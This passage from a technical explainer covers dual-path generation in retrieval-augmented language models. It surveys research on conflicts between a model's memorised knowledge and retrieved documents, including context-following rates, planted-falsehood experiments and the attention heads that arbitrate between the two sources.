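# Dual-path generation from a language model's memory and retrieved evidence

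## Answers from memory and answers from documents

Dual-path generation is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model answers each question twice. In one run it gets only the question, so its answer has to come from what training stored in its weights. In the other it also gets documents that a search system retrieved for that question. The two answers often match. When they differ, a further step has to reconcile them, and dual-path methods differ mainly in where they put that step and what rule it applies.

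Parametric knowledge, or more loosely memory, is what a model can state from its trained weights (also called parameters) alone, with no document in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Context is text that someone places in the prompt for the model to use, here mostly retrieved documents. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation, makes parametric knowledge measurable by equating it with the model's response to the query in isolation, so wrong answers from memory count too.

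A memorised fact can go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) illustrates this with the change of men's football World Cup champion. Argentina won in 2022, so a model whose training text ends between then and mid-2026 will probably name Argentina as the current champion. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final on July 19, 2026 (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026).

The weights stay the same until somebody changes them, and changing them has drawbacks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that direct edits can leave a model's knowledge inconsistent, while continued training takes a lot of computation and can erase things the model had learned. Retrieving a document avoids both problems because it leaves the weights alone, but the old answer, Argentina, then remains in the weights and conflicts with the document.

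### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their parametric memory was BART, a text generator with 400 million weights. Their "non-parametric memory" was an index of Wikipedia as of December 2018, in 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every chunk into vectors (lists of numbers) and picked the $K$ chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector. BART then read the question joined to each of those chunks. In one of the two versions they built, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over chunks $z$:

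$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever assigns to a chunk, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability BART assigns to the answer given that chunk. On Natural Questions, a test set of real search-engine queries, this system got 44.5% of answers exactly right, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model working from memory alone.

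Lewis and colleagues then tested the effect of changing the documents while keeping the model's weights fixed. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one. The model named the 2016 leader 70% of the time with the 2016 index, and the 2018 leader 68% of the time with the 2018 index. Accuracy fell to 12% and 4% when the index and the leaders came from different years. The answers therefore depended largely on the documents, and swapping the index updated the system without retraining.

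That system still relied partly on memory, though. On the Natural Questions items where no retrieved chunk contained the right answer, the model got 11.8% right. In another task, the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, using one document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and a different one to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. The documents had little influence on the rest of each title, and BART could complete "The Sun" correctly with no documents. A single sentence can therefore take some of its words from documents and others from the weights, which is one reason several later methods work word by word.

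Many later systems keep the pipeline but drop the joint training. *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which splits the documents into chunks, turns the chunks into vectors, finds the $k$ chunks most similar to the question, and generates an answer from a prompt containing those chunks and the question. A survey, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), describes much the same sequence.

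### From a prompt to an answer, and how to score it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step $t$ it takes the prompt $x$ and the tokens it has produced so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a score $s_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

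The system picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Adding a document $c$ to the prompt can change all of those scores, so the same model gives two distributions for the next token, $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ without the document and $p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$ with it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) treats the discrepancy between them as the influence of the context.

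Log-odds put that influence into one number. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Between two competing answers, the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log P(\text{context answer}) - \log P(\text{memory answer})$$

Fouilhé and colleagues track this same gap on prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for that country's capital. As a second example alongside the World Cup one, suppose the model's memory answer for the capital of France is Paris and a document says Lyon. Without the document, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 and Lyon 0.01 (the numbers here are invented). The log-odds of Lyon over Paris are then $\ln(0.01/0.90) \approx -4.5$, heavily in favour of memory. If the document moves Lyon to 0.60 and Paris to 0.30, the log-odds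 become $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, and the model will probably answer Lyon. When each answer is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and the log-odds equal the difference between the raw scores, $s_{\text{Lyon}} - s_{\text{Paris}}$, so a method that adds 2 to one of the scores moves the log-odds by exactly 2.

The usual score for finished answers is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after normalising the text, which typically means ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation. If a question has several acceptable answers, matching any one of them counts. Chen and colleagues call EM a strict measure and report it beside F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Under EM, "the Spanish national team" earns nothing if the only reference answer is "Spain".

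If a method fixes $C$ wrong answers and breaks $H$ right ones out of $N$, average EM changes by $100(C-H)/N$ points, so $C$ and $H$ can't be recovered from the average alone. This limitation matters more for conflicts. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) counts both for add-on modules that store retrieved knowledge in trained weights. Over 38,627 questions, a module called MLP Memory fixed 633 answers and broke 482. The net gain of about 0.4 points hides the fact that the module broke roughly three right answers for every four wrong ones it fixed. A second module, ResMem, fixed 704 and broke 381.

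### One pass or two

In ordinary RAG, the model receives the question and the retrieved documents together and produces one answer in a single pass. Any disagreement between the documents and the model's memory is resolved internally. If the answer is "Spain", the output doesn't show whether the model would have answered "Argentina" without the documents or "Spain" anyway.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that this arrangement limits RAG more than the quality of the search does. They say the model sometimes ignores a retrieved detail in favour of what it learned in training, and sometimes inserts the detail clumsily and disrupts the reasoning around it. In a preliminary test on 500 questions, they found one or the other in 67.3% of responses. That figure combines both failures, so it does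 not show how often the model favours its memory over a document.

Dual-path generation makes both answers explicit. On the memory path, the model receives only the question and produces the memory answer. On the retrieval path, it receives the question and the documents and produces the context answer. A reconciling step then builds the final response from the two. The extra run takes more time and computation, but it shows where the answers disagree, so a system can act on the disagreement by a stated rule.

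Most such rules center on arbitration, or choosing which source to follow for a single question or token. This choice can happen at several points.

- Before retrieval, Chen and colleagues have the model answer once directly and once with the help of a passage it wrote itself, and they search for documents only if the two answers differ.
- Between finished answers, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, collect a memory answer and a context answer and then choose, either through the model's own reasoning or by a fixed rule about confidence.
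- Between texts, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, have the model write down what it remembers as passages, label every passage with its source, and consolidate them with the retrieved ones before answering.
- Between token probabilities, *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) compares the distributions with and without the context at every step and boosts the tokens that the context made more likely.
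- In training, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) samples answers with and without the documents and rewards the correct ones, so that a single run can do the arbitrating afterwards.

The boundaries are loose. Chen and colleagues call their scheme dual-path although neither of its first two runs receives a retrieved document, and Zhao and colleagues train the retrieval path and also fuse the two answers during generation. Xu and colleagues note that some researchers want models to present both answers, each tied to its source, and let the user decide.

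### Kinds of conflict

The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts knowledge conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the documents support a different answer from the one the model gives from memory. In an inter-context conflict, the documents contradict each other, as when a search returns one article from 2023 and another from August 2026 on who holds the World Cup. In an intra-memory conflict, the information stored in the model is inconsistent, and the model gives different answers to two phrasings of the same question.

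The subject here is context-memory conflict, the disagreement that the two paths expose. Other kinds of conflict also affect it. For example, a model with an intra-memory conflict might give a different answer from memory if the question were phrased differently. Whether a document conflicts with memory also depends on the model, so Xu and colleagues advise testing each model on questions selected to fit that model's memory. The article on Spain's victory contradicts the memory of a model trained in 2025, but probably not that of a model trained on text from late 2026.

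Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two causes that call for opposite responses. One is temporal misalignment, in which the facts have changed since training and the document is right. The other is misinformation, either accidental or planted by an attacker, which makes the document wrong. They criticised the methods available in 2024 for failing to distinguish these causes and always favouring one source.

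The model's memory and the retrieved context can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* supplies the names correction, resistance and agreement. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports results for all four cases.

| Case | Memory | Context | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | wrong | right | change its answer | Memory answer Argentina; a document reports that Spain won the 2026 final |
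| Resistance | right | wrong | keep its answer | Memory answer Paris; a document gives Lyon |
| Agreement | right | right | give the shared answer | Memory answer Paris; a document gives Paris |
| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | follow neither | Memory answer Argentina; an article from 2023 also gives Argentina |

The last row shows a limit of comparing answers. Memory and an old article can both give Argentina, so no conflict appears even though the answer is out of date. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the two sources err independently, and there is little assurance of that when the model was trained on the same web that the search engine indexes.

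Cases where both answers are wrong also limit the accuracy of arbitration, because a rule that only picks between two answers cannot produce a third. Huang and colleagues calculate this limit for a test that pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect document. A model could in principle reach 100% with the correct documents, but with the incorrect ones it can do no better than its accuracy from memory, $a$. The best possible average is therefore $(1+a)/2$, or 80% for a model that gets 60% right from memory.

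Systems that do more than choose between the two answers can sometimes exceed this ceiling. After the training described in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered some questions for which the answers from memory and from documents were both wrong: 22.6% of them on one question set and 11.9% on another. That training also rewards accuracy without documents, so the model may have learned to recall some answers that it missed before.

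Correction and resistance are the hard cases because the system has two different answers, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. A system that always follows the document answers Spain and Lyon, while one that always follows memory answers Argentina and Paris, so each gets one answer wrong. Neither habit is a safe default, because each source was right in about half of the conflicts in the real search results that Wang and colleagues examined. A model's context-following rate measures how often it gives the document's answer on conflict questions. Published rates differ so much that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) lists them as contradictions that need explaining.

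## What models do when a document contradicts their memory

In ordinary RAG, the model must resolve any conflict between its memory and the documents in a single pass. Since 2021, researchers have studied these conflicts by putting an answer that contradicts the model's memory in the prompt and counting how often the model repeats it. Published rates range from under half to nearly 100%. Differences in the inserted text, the wording of the prompt and the scoring explain much of that range.

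### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested T5 after training it further to answer questions from a passage. They created conflicts by taking real passages and replacing every mention of the answer, which was a name, date or number, with another of the same type. They counted only the questions that the model answered correctly with the unedited text. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

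Their measure is the memorization ratio. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio on familiar answers rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

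*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* summarises this work as showing that models ignored the document about 47% of the time. That figure is not in the original paper and looks like a reversal. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) restate the result as 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers taken from the passage. The other 36% were neither. The memorization ratio excludes these, so on that measure the same model followed the passage 73% of the time.

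The high figure comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They had each model answer a question from memory and write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped cases where a passage failed to support its answer or where the model changed its answer after reading its own passage. The model then chose between the memory answer, the other answer and "uncertain".

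ChatGPT kept its memory answer in 3.7% of cases, so the often-quoted 96% rate of following the passages is correct, although the prompt contained two contradicting passages rather than one. Eight models followed the passages 84% to 98% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, one small model, Vicuna-7B, followed the passages only 55% of the time.

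These numbers combine cases where the model should have switched to the document's answer with cases where it should have kept its own. Before filtering, ChatGPT's answers from memory on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right (44.4% against 44.6%). When memory was wrong, the contradicting passage gave the true answer, so switching was correct.

The two studies differ too much for a comparison of 47% with 96% to isolate the effect of fluent text. Xie and colleagues have better evidence, because they also tried name swaps on the eight models they tested. The models tended to keep their answers from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. But the text around a swapped name could still point to the original answer. One example made London the capital of the USA but left the Washington Monument in the same sentence.

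Models also followed the contradicting passage less often when the prompt included a passage supporting their memory answer. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its memory answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 kept its own 65% of the time. The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama 2 7B kept its memory answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second. When the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT's rate of following it fell from 57% to 19%, but cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

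### Many passages at once

Chen, Zhang and Choi repeated the name swaps with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages together. They changed the answer in every passage. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1% when the system was trained and tested with one passage per question, and 3.6% with 100.

*Three Regimes* attributes the drop to the volume of evidence in the prompt, but the results suggest that training was the main cause. A version that trained on 100 passages and then read only one had a ratio of 1.5%. On a second question set, TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.8% with one passage in both training and testing, 13.3% after training on 100 and reading one, and 8.5% with 100 in both. One retrieved passage contained the right answer for about half of the Natural Questions items, and 100 passages for 89%, so a model that trains on 100 usually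 finds the answer in the text. Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the quality of the search results in training. The worse the results were, the more the model later relied on memory.

Memory seemed to matter again when the passages disagreed with each other. After the researchers changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They attribute the preference to memory, but an unedited passage probably also fits the question better than an edited one, which would favor the original answer too.

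### A controlled test on five models

*Three Regimes* proposes that studies disagree because researchers put models in different situations. If a document stands alone, its coherence should matter most. If the document competes with the model's own answer, the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the task names a source, the outcome should depend on that instruction. The paper takes this last distinction from Sun, Bai and Dredze's work on task types.

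The author, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, tested this in May 2026 on 450 PopQA questions, in three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. Each question got one false sentence, with an answer drawn at random from those to questions of the same kind. Five models and 9,970 calls covered these conditions:

- Baseline: the question alone (2,250 calls).
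- Lone sentence: the false sentence, then the question (2,250 calls).
- Reported answer: one message that begins "You said", quotes the model's baseline answer, and then gives the false sentence and the question (2,250 calls).
- Earlier turn: a conversation in which the model has already given its baseline answer, followed by a message that begins "New source disagrees" and gives the false sentence and the question (2,220 calls).
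- Named source: the false sentence as a "document", with an instruction either to use only that document or to use the model's own knowledge (1,000 calls, on 100 questions).

The table gives the share of questions each model got right from memory and, for each condition, the share on which it gave the false answer.

| Model | Right from memory | Lone sentence | Reported answer | Earlier turn | Told to use own knowledge |
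|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Claude followed a single false sentence 99.1% of the time, but 85.1% of the time after committing to its own answer. For GPT-5.5, the effect of commitment depended on its form. Quoting the model's answer back to it had almost no effect on how often it followed the false sentence, while placing the same answer in an earlier turn lowered that rate by 14 points.

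Popularity hardly mattered for a lone sentence, except with Llama. In the earlier-turn condition it mattered for most models. Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about famous ones. Llama went from 84.6% to 53.8%, and Gemini only from 96.0% to 94.5%. In a regression on the logarithm of page views, each extra unit cut the odds of following by 31–40%, depending on the model. (The paper's discussion of safety says that GPT-5.5 followed context on 94.6% of famous facts. Its results table has 71.0% there, and 94.6% for the obscure ones.)

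The comparison between the lone sentence and the earlier turn is flawed because only the earlier-turn message opens with "New source disagrees". A model might switch less often after an earlier turn because it has committed to an answer or because the prompt has flagged a dispute, and no condition separates the two explanations. DeepSeek's low switch rate of 53.4% also isn't mostly due to keeping its answer, since 25.5% of its responses in that condition matched neither source.

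The memory answers were often wrong as well. Because the planted answers were random, there were almost no cases in which the document corrected a wrong memory. A model should therefore have kept its answer if it was right, but had no good option if it was wrong. Models are presumably also right more often about popular subjects, and the regression doesn't control for this. In the reported-answer condition, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong from memory and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant gap.

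Single sentences are also a poor substitute for retrieved documents. They give no source, date or argument, and some are absurd. One named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul, and another named John Farrow, who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began, as its director. Every planted sentence had the same blunt form, so the study does not test its claim that coherence decides what happens when a document stands alone. One person also designed the prompts, the sentences and the scoring rule, which makes the larger replication later in 2026 valuable.

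### Is following the sentence an error?

Someone who writes a statement and then asks a question about it usually wants the answer the statement gives. Reading-comprehension tests work like this, and so do questions about a novel or a company's internal policy. The lone-sentence prompt includes no instruction to check the statement, so a rate of 99% could simply mean that the model interpreted the request in the usual way.

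In the named-source condition, all five models gave the document's false answer in essentially every case when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three commercial models, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, gave the false answer on only 6–12% of questions. The false sentence was in the prompt both times, so the remembered answer was evidently still available to these three models, and the instruction changed their interpretation of what the user wanted.

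Llama and DeepSeek, by contrast, repeated the false answer on 50.6% and 70.8% of questions, respectively, even when explicitly told not to rely on the document, which is an error under any interpretation. Under that instruction, Llama still followed the document more often on questions about obscure subjects (56%) than on those about famous ones (27%).

The charitable reading, that the model takes the sentence as a premise, only partly applies to RAG. In RAG a search engine supplies the text, often without the user seeing it, and the user probably wants the true answer. A model that treats retrieved sentences as premises will repeat a planted falsehood. So if a model often follows a bare sentence over its memory, that is weak evidence of a defect in the model, but a good reason to tell it in the RAG prompt how far to trust the documents.

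### Thirty-one models and five wordings

In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested small models on prompts that stated a false capital for a country. They also traced the choice between the stated capital and the remembered one to particular attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Fouilhé and colleagues published a replication in September 2026, covering 31 models with public weights from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and about 1,900 on other relations, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

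Larger models kept their memory answers more often. The rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53 over all relations, although it varied by family and was negative for Pythia on company headquarters. Some of the effect comes from larger models knowing more. Without any contradiction, Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest version tested to 53% in the largest. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book, so they had no correct memory to override when they repeated the false author. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with the memorization ratio, which cannot distinguish a model that follows the text from one that never knew the original answer.

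In 17 of the 31 models, how often a country appears in ordinary text predicted how often the model kept its memory answer. Pythia-12B kept its memory answer on 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. The researchers suggest that these models, which trained on far more text, may have stored even rare facts firmly. A simpler but at most partial explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it kept its memory answer on less than 3% of prompts in every tenth, so any effect of frequency would be hard to see. The version without post-training kept its memory answer on between 21% and 32% of prompts in each tenth and also showed no trend.

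Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised reliance on memory in some models and lowered it in others. On average, it lowered reliance by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The shifts were larger for book authors, where post-training lowered reliance by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B Instruct.

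Fouilhé and colleagues also tested fluent text, which *Three Regimes* did not. They replaced the one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The share of answers that followed the context rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and by 57 in Qwen3-Base-8B. This fits the findings of Xie and colleagues, but coherence may not be the only cause, because a passage that elaborates on a claim also tends to repeat it. Simply stating the false capital twice brought that share to between 85% and 97% in Pythia models of every size.

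Even unrelated text could have a large effect. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false capital and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. It fell back to 41% when they moved the false statement to the end of the biology text, right before the question. In other model families, the same insertion often lowered the rate, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the base version of Ministral-3-3B. Much longer prompts seem to favour memory. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models built for long inputs increasingly relied on memory as the context grew.

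Question wording had the largest effect. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt continued "Q: What is the capital of [country]? A:", but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of [country] is". For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 2.1% and 95.2%. The paper's abstract puts the largest swing at 80 points, but its results show swings of up to 95. Only GPT-2 was fairly stable across five wordings, with swings of 7 to 16 points.

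In many of these experiments, a model can score as following the document just by copying a name of the right type, so some of the answers counted as following may not depend on what the statement says. When the researchers changed the statement to say that the capital is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still preferred London 97% of the time, as often as before. In the largest, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. Chen, Zhang and Choi had found something similar with longer passages. After they negated every sentence that contained the answer, so that a team "did not win" its division, their 100-passage model still gave the original answer 71% of the time.

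### Why one rate can't describe a model

Context-following rates swing so widely partly because the scoring assigns each answer wholly to one source. The rate is roughly the share of questions on which the log-odds of the context answer over the memory answer are above zero. Suppose these log-odds lie between 0.5 and 1.5 on every question (the numbers are invented), so the model follows the context 100% of the time. A change of wording that lowers them all by 2 brings the rate to 0%, although the model's weights and the false statement in the context are the same.

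A rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, kind of text, set of questions and scoring rule. Changing two or three words in the prompt can make Qwen3-14B appear to ignore either its memory or the document almost entirely. Fouilhé and colleagues gave assistant models raw text without the usual chat formatting and allowed them only ten tokens, which limits how far the exact numbers can be trusted, especially for models designed to reason first. But raw prompts don't fully explain the sensitivity to wording, because Claude went from 100% to 7.6% through an ordinary chat interface when the instruction changed.

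Planted conflicts are also a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarises a comparison between synthetic tests and evidence that researchers had retrieved for fact-checking. Knowledge conflicts were rare in the retrieved evidence, and models rejected the context less often than synthetic tests suggested.

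Prompt wording matters when judging dual-path methods because the usual baseline is a single pass with one particular prompt. If a method raises context-following by ten points over that baseline, rewording the prompt might have produced the same gain without extra computation.

### Facts that change over time

Outdated facts are one of the main reasons to retrieve documents, but Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that models do not give them up easily. They sorted facts by their editing history in Wikidata, calling a fact static if nobody had edited it and temporal if it had several edits. They paired each question with a Wikipedia snippet, either in its original form or with a similar entity in place of the answer. They counted a model as persuaded if it adopted the snippet's answer after giving a different one from memory.

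Llama 2 switched to the snippet's answer on 78% of static items and 61% of temporal ones. The figures were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45% for Qwen2. The researchers attribute the lower temporal rates to changing facts leaving several competing answers in the weights, which are harder for a snippet to displace than a single answer.

They also measured how far a snippet shifted the whole distribution of a model's answers. In Llama 2, the size of the shift had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits to a temporal fact, 0.10 with the popularity of the subject, and only 0.003 with the model's uncertainty before it read the snippet. This last result is a problem for any system that uses uncertainty to predict whether a document will change the answer. However, all the relationships are weak, and a regression on edits, popularity and uncertainty explained only 14% of the variation.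 All three models tested had about 7 billion parameters.

"Resistance" may be the wrong word for most of these failures. With the snippet in the prompt, Llama 2 missed the snippet's answer on about 15% of static items and 34% of temporal ones, but it repeated its earlier answer on only 6% and 9%. Most of the additional failures on temporal items were therefore some other answer, which fits a mixture in memory better than one firmly held fact.

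*Three Regimes* tested for the same effect in its PopQA questions and found none after controlling for popularity. This is weak evidence against Marjanović and colleagues' finding, because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the test counted edits to the subject's whole Wikidata entry rather than to the fact in question.

### When text suppresses a correct memory

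Even a document that does not contradict a model's memory can stop the model from using that memory. Xie and colleagues gave models passages that resembled the question but concerned other subjects. ChatGPT gave the answer from its memory 9.8% of the time with one such passage and 5.9% with three. It mostly chose "uncertain", which is defensible because the prompt told it to answer according to the given information and did not mention its own knowledge. Llama 2 7B picked an answer from the irrelevant passage 92% of the time, which the prompt does not justify.

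In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity by telling models to combine the given information with their own knowledge. For example, they first confirmed that a model knew the shape of the Earth. Then they told it that an invented person called Z-man was born on Earth and asked a question that required both facts, namely the shape of the planet where Z-man was born.

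On questions about invented organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36% of the time with no information and 60% of the time when given the new fact. Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose from 24% to 63%, while that of OpenAI's o1 fell from 66% to 46%. Some of the low starting figures may reflect guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice. Cheng and colleagues report that all six models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases involving scientific facts. *Three Regimes* applies that figure to all three of the study's subject areas, which goes beyond what Cheng and colleagues report.

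A firmer instruction told the models that the information was not sufficient and that they should use their own knowledge. This reduced the share of "unknown" answers to 27% for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. Writing the remembered fact into the prompt beside the new one reduced it much further, to 8% for GPT-4o and almost zero for Llama, even though the models had already recalled that fact on their own.

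## How the network settles the conflict

When a model has read "The capital of France is Lyon" and must then name the capital, its answer depends on the sum of many small contributions, some favouring Paris and others Lyon. Researchers can measure and change these contributions if the model's weights are public. This work shows how far memory and context can be separated within a single pass, the alternative to running the model separately for each source.

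### From the prompt to a score

The models studied here are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. Each token carries a vector that every layer adds to, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting some tokens more than others. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and adds information that training stored in its weights. If $x_i^l$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

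$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is the combined output of the layer's heads and $m_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Because the stream is a sum, the log-odds of Lyon over Paris are, apart from a rescaling step, also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward layer. Suppose the log-odds are 0.7 and one head contributes −1 (the numbers are invented). Switching that head off raises the log-odds to 1.7 if the other terms stay the same. They often change, because later layers take the changed stream as their input.

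*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages, applied here to the Paris and Lyon example. Early feed-forward layers first add associations to tokens such as "France". Attention heads then carry the question to the final token, first the relation ("capital of") and then the country. In later layers, some heads extract Paris from what the model associates with "France", while others copy Lyon from the false sentence. The conflict arises at this last stage. This fits the 31-model replication, where Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

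### Reading and editing a run

Three methods supply most of the evidence.

- The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by $W_U$, as if the network ended there. It might give Paris at one layer and Lyon ten layers later. It shows which answer is readable at a layer, but not whether later layers use it.
- Switching off a head means setting its output to zero and measuring how the answer's probability changes. Researchers also multiply the output by a factor $\alpha$, where a value above 1 strengthens the head and a negative value reverses its effect.
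- Activation patching uses two prompts. The researcher saves a component's output from one run and inserts it into the other. If a head's output from a prompt without "Lyon" restores the answer Paris, that head was carrying some of the false sentence's influence.

Jin and colleagues used a stricter form called path patching. They replaced the false capital with a marker for an unknown word and recorded every head's output. Then they ran the original prompt again, taking one head's output from the altered run and freezing all the other heads at their original values. Freezing the other heads keeps any effect that passes through them out of the measurement.

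### Memory heads and context heads

The early studies found heads that seemed to belong to one source. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the remembered capital over the false one. They chose a head in layer 15 that favoured memory and multiplied its output by −0.7. Over 62,992 prompts, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract says 88%.)

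Pushing the model toward memory answers was harder, and strengthening the same head raised them only to about 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) makes the same point in its full title, which calls copying "easier to induce than recall". The layer-15 head was also narrow in scope. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, and on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, the same edit reduced context answers as well as memory answers.

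Jin and colleagues named the two groups memory heads and context heads, and suggested that their roles were mutually exclusive. They ranked heads by path patching and removed those that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when they wanted memory, and the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8% when they wanted context. In these tests, recall was therefore no harder to induce than copying. Heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, but these topics are all geographical. They did not test how the removals affected the models' other abilities.

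Their tracing shows that even a false sentence can help a model answer from memory. On prompts where GPT-2 XL would give its memory answer, blocking the final token's attention to the false capital made that answer more likely, but blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the answer less likely. When the prompt also contained a sentence with the true capital, GPT-2 XL gave that capital 97.6% of the time, copying it from the text instead of recalling it. This may help explain why Cheng and colleagues' models did better with a remembered fact written into the prompt than with an instruction to use their stored knowledge.

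### What the "factual" heads do

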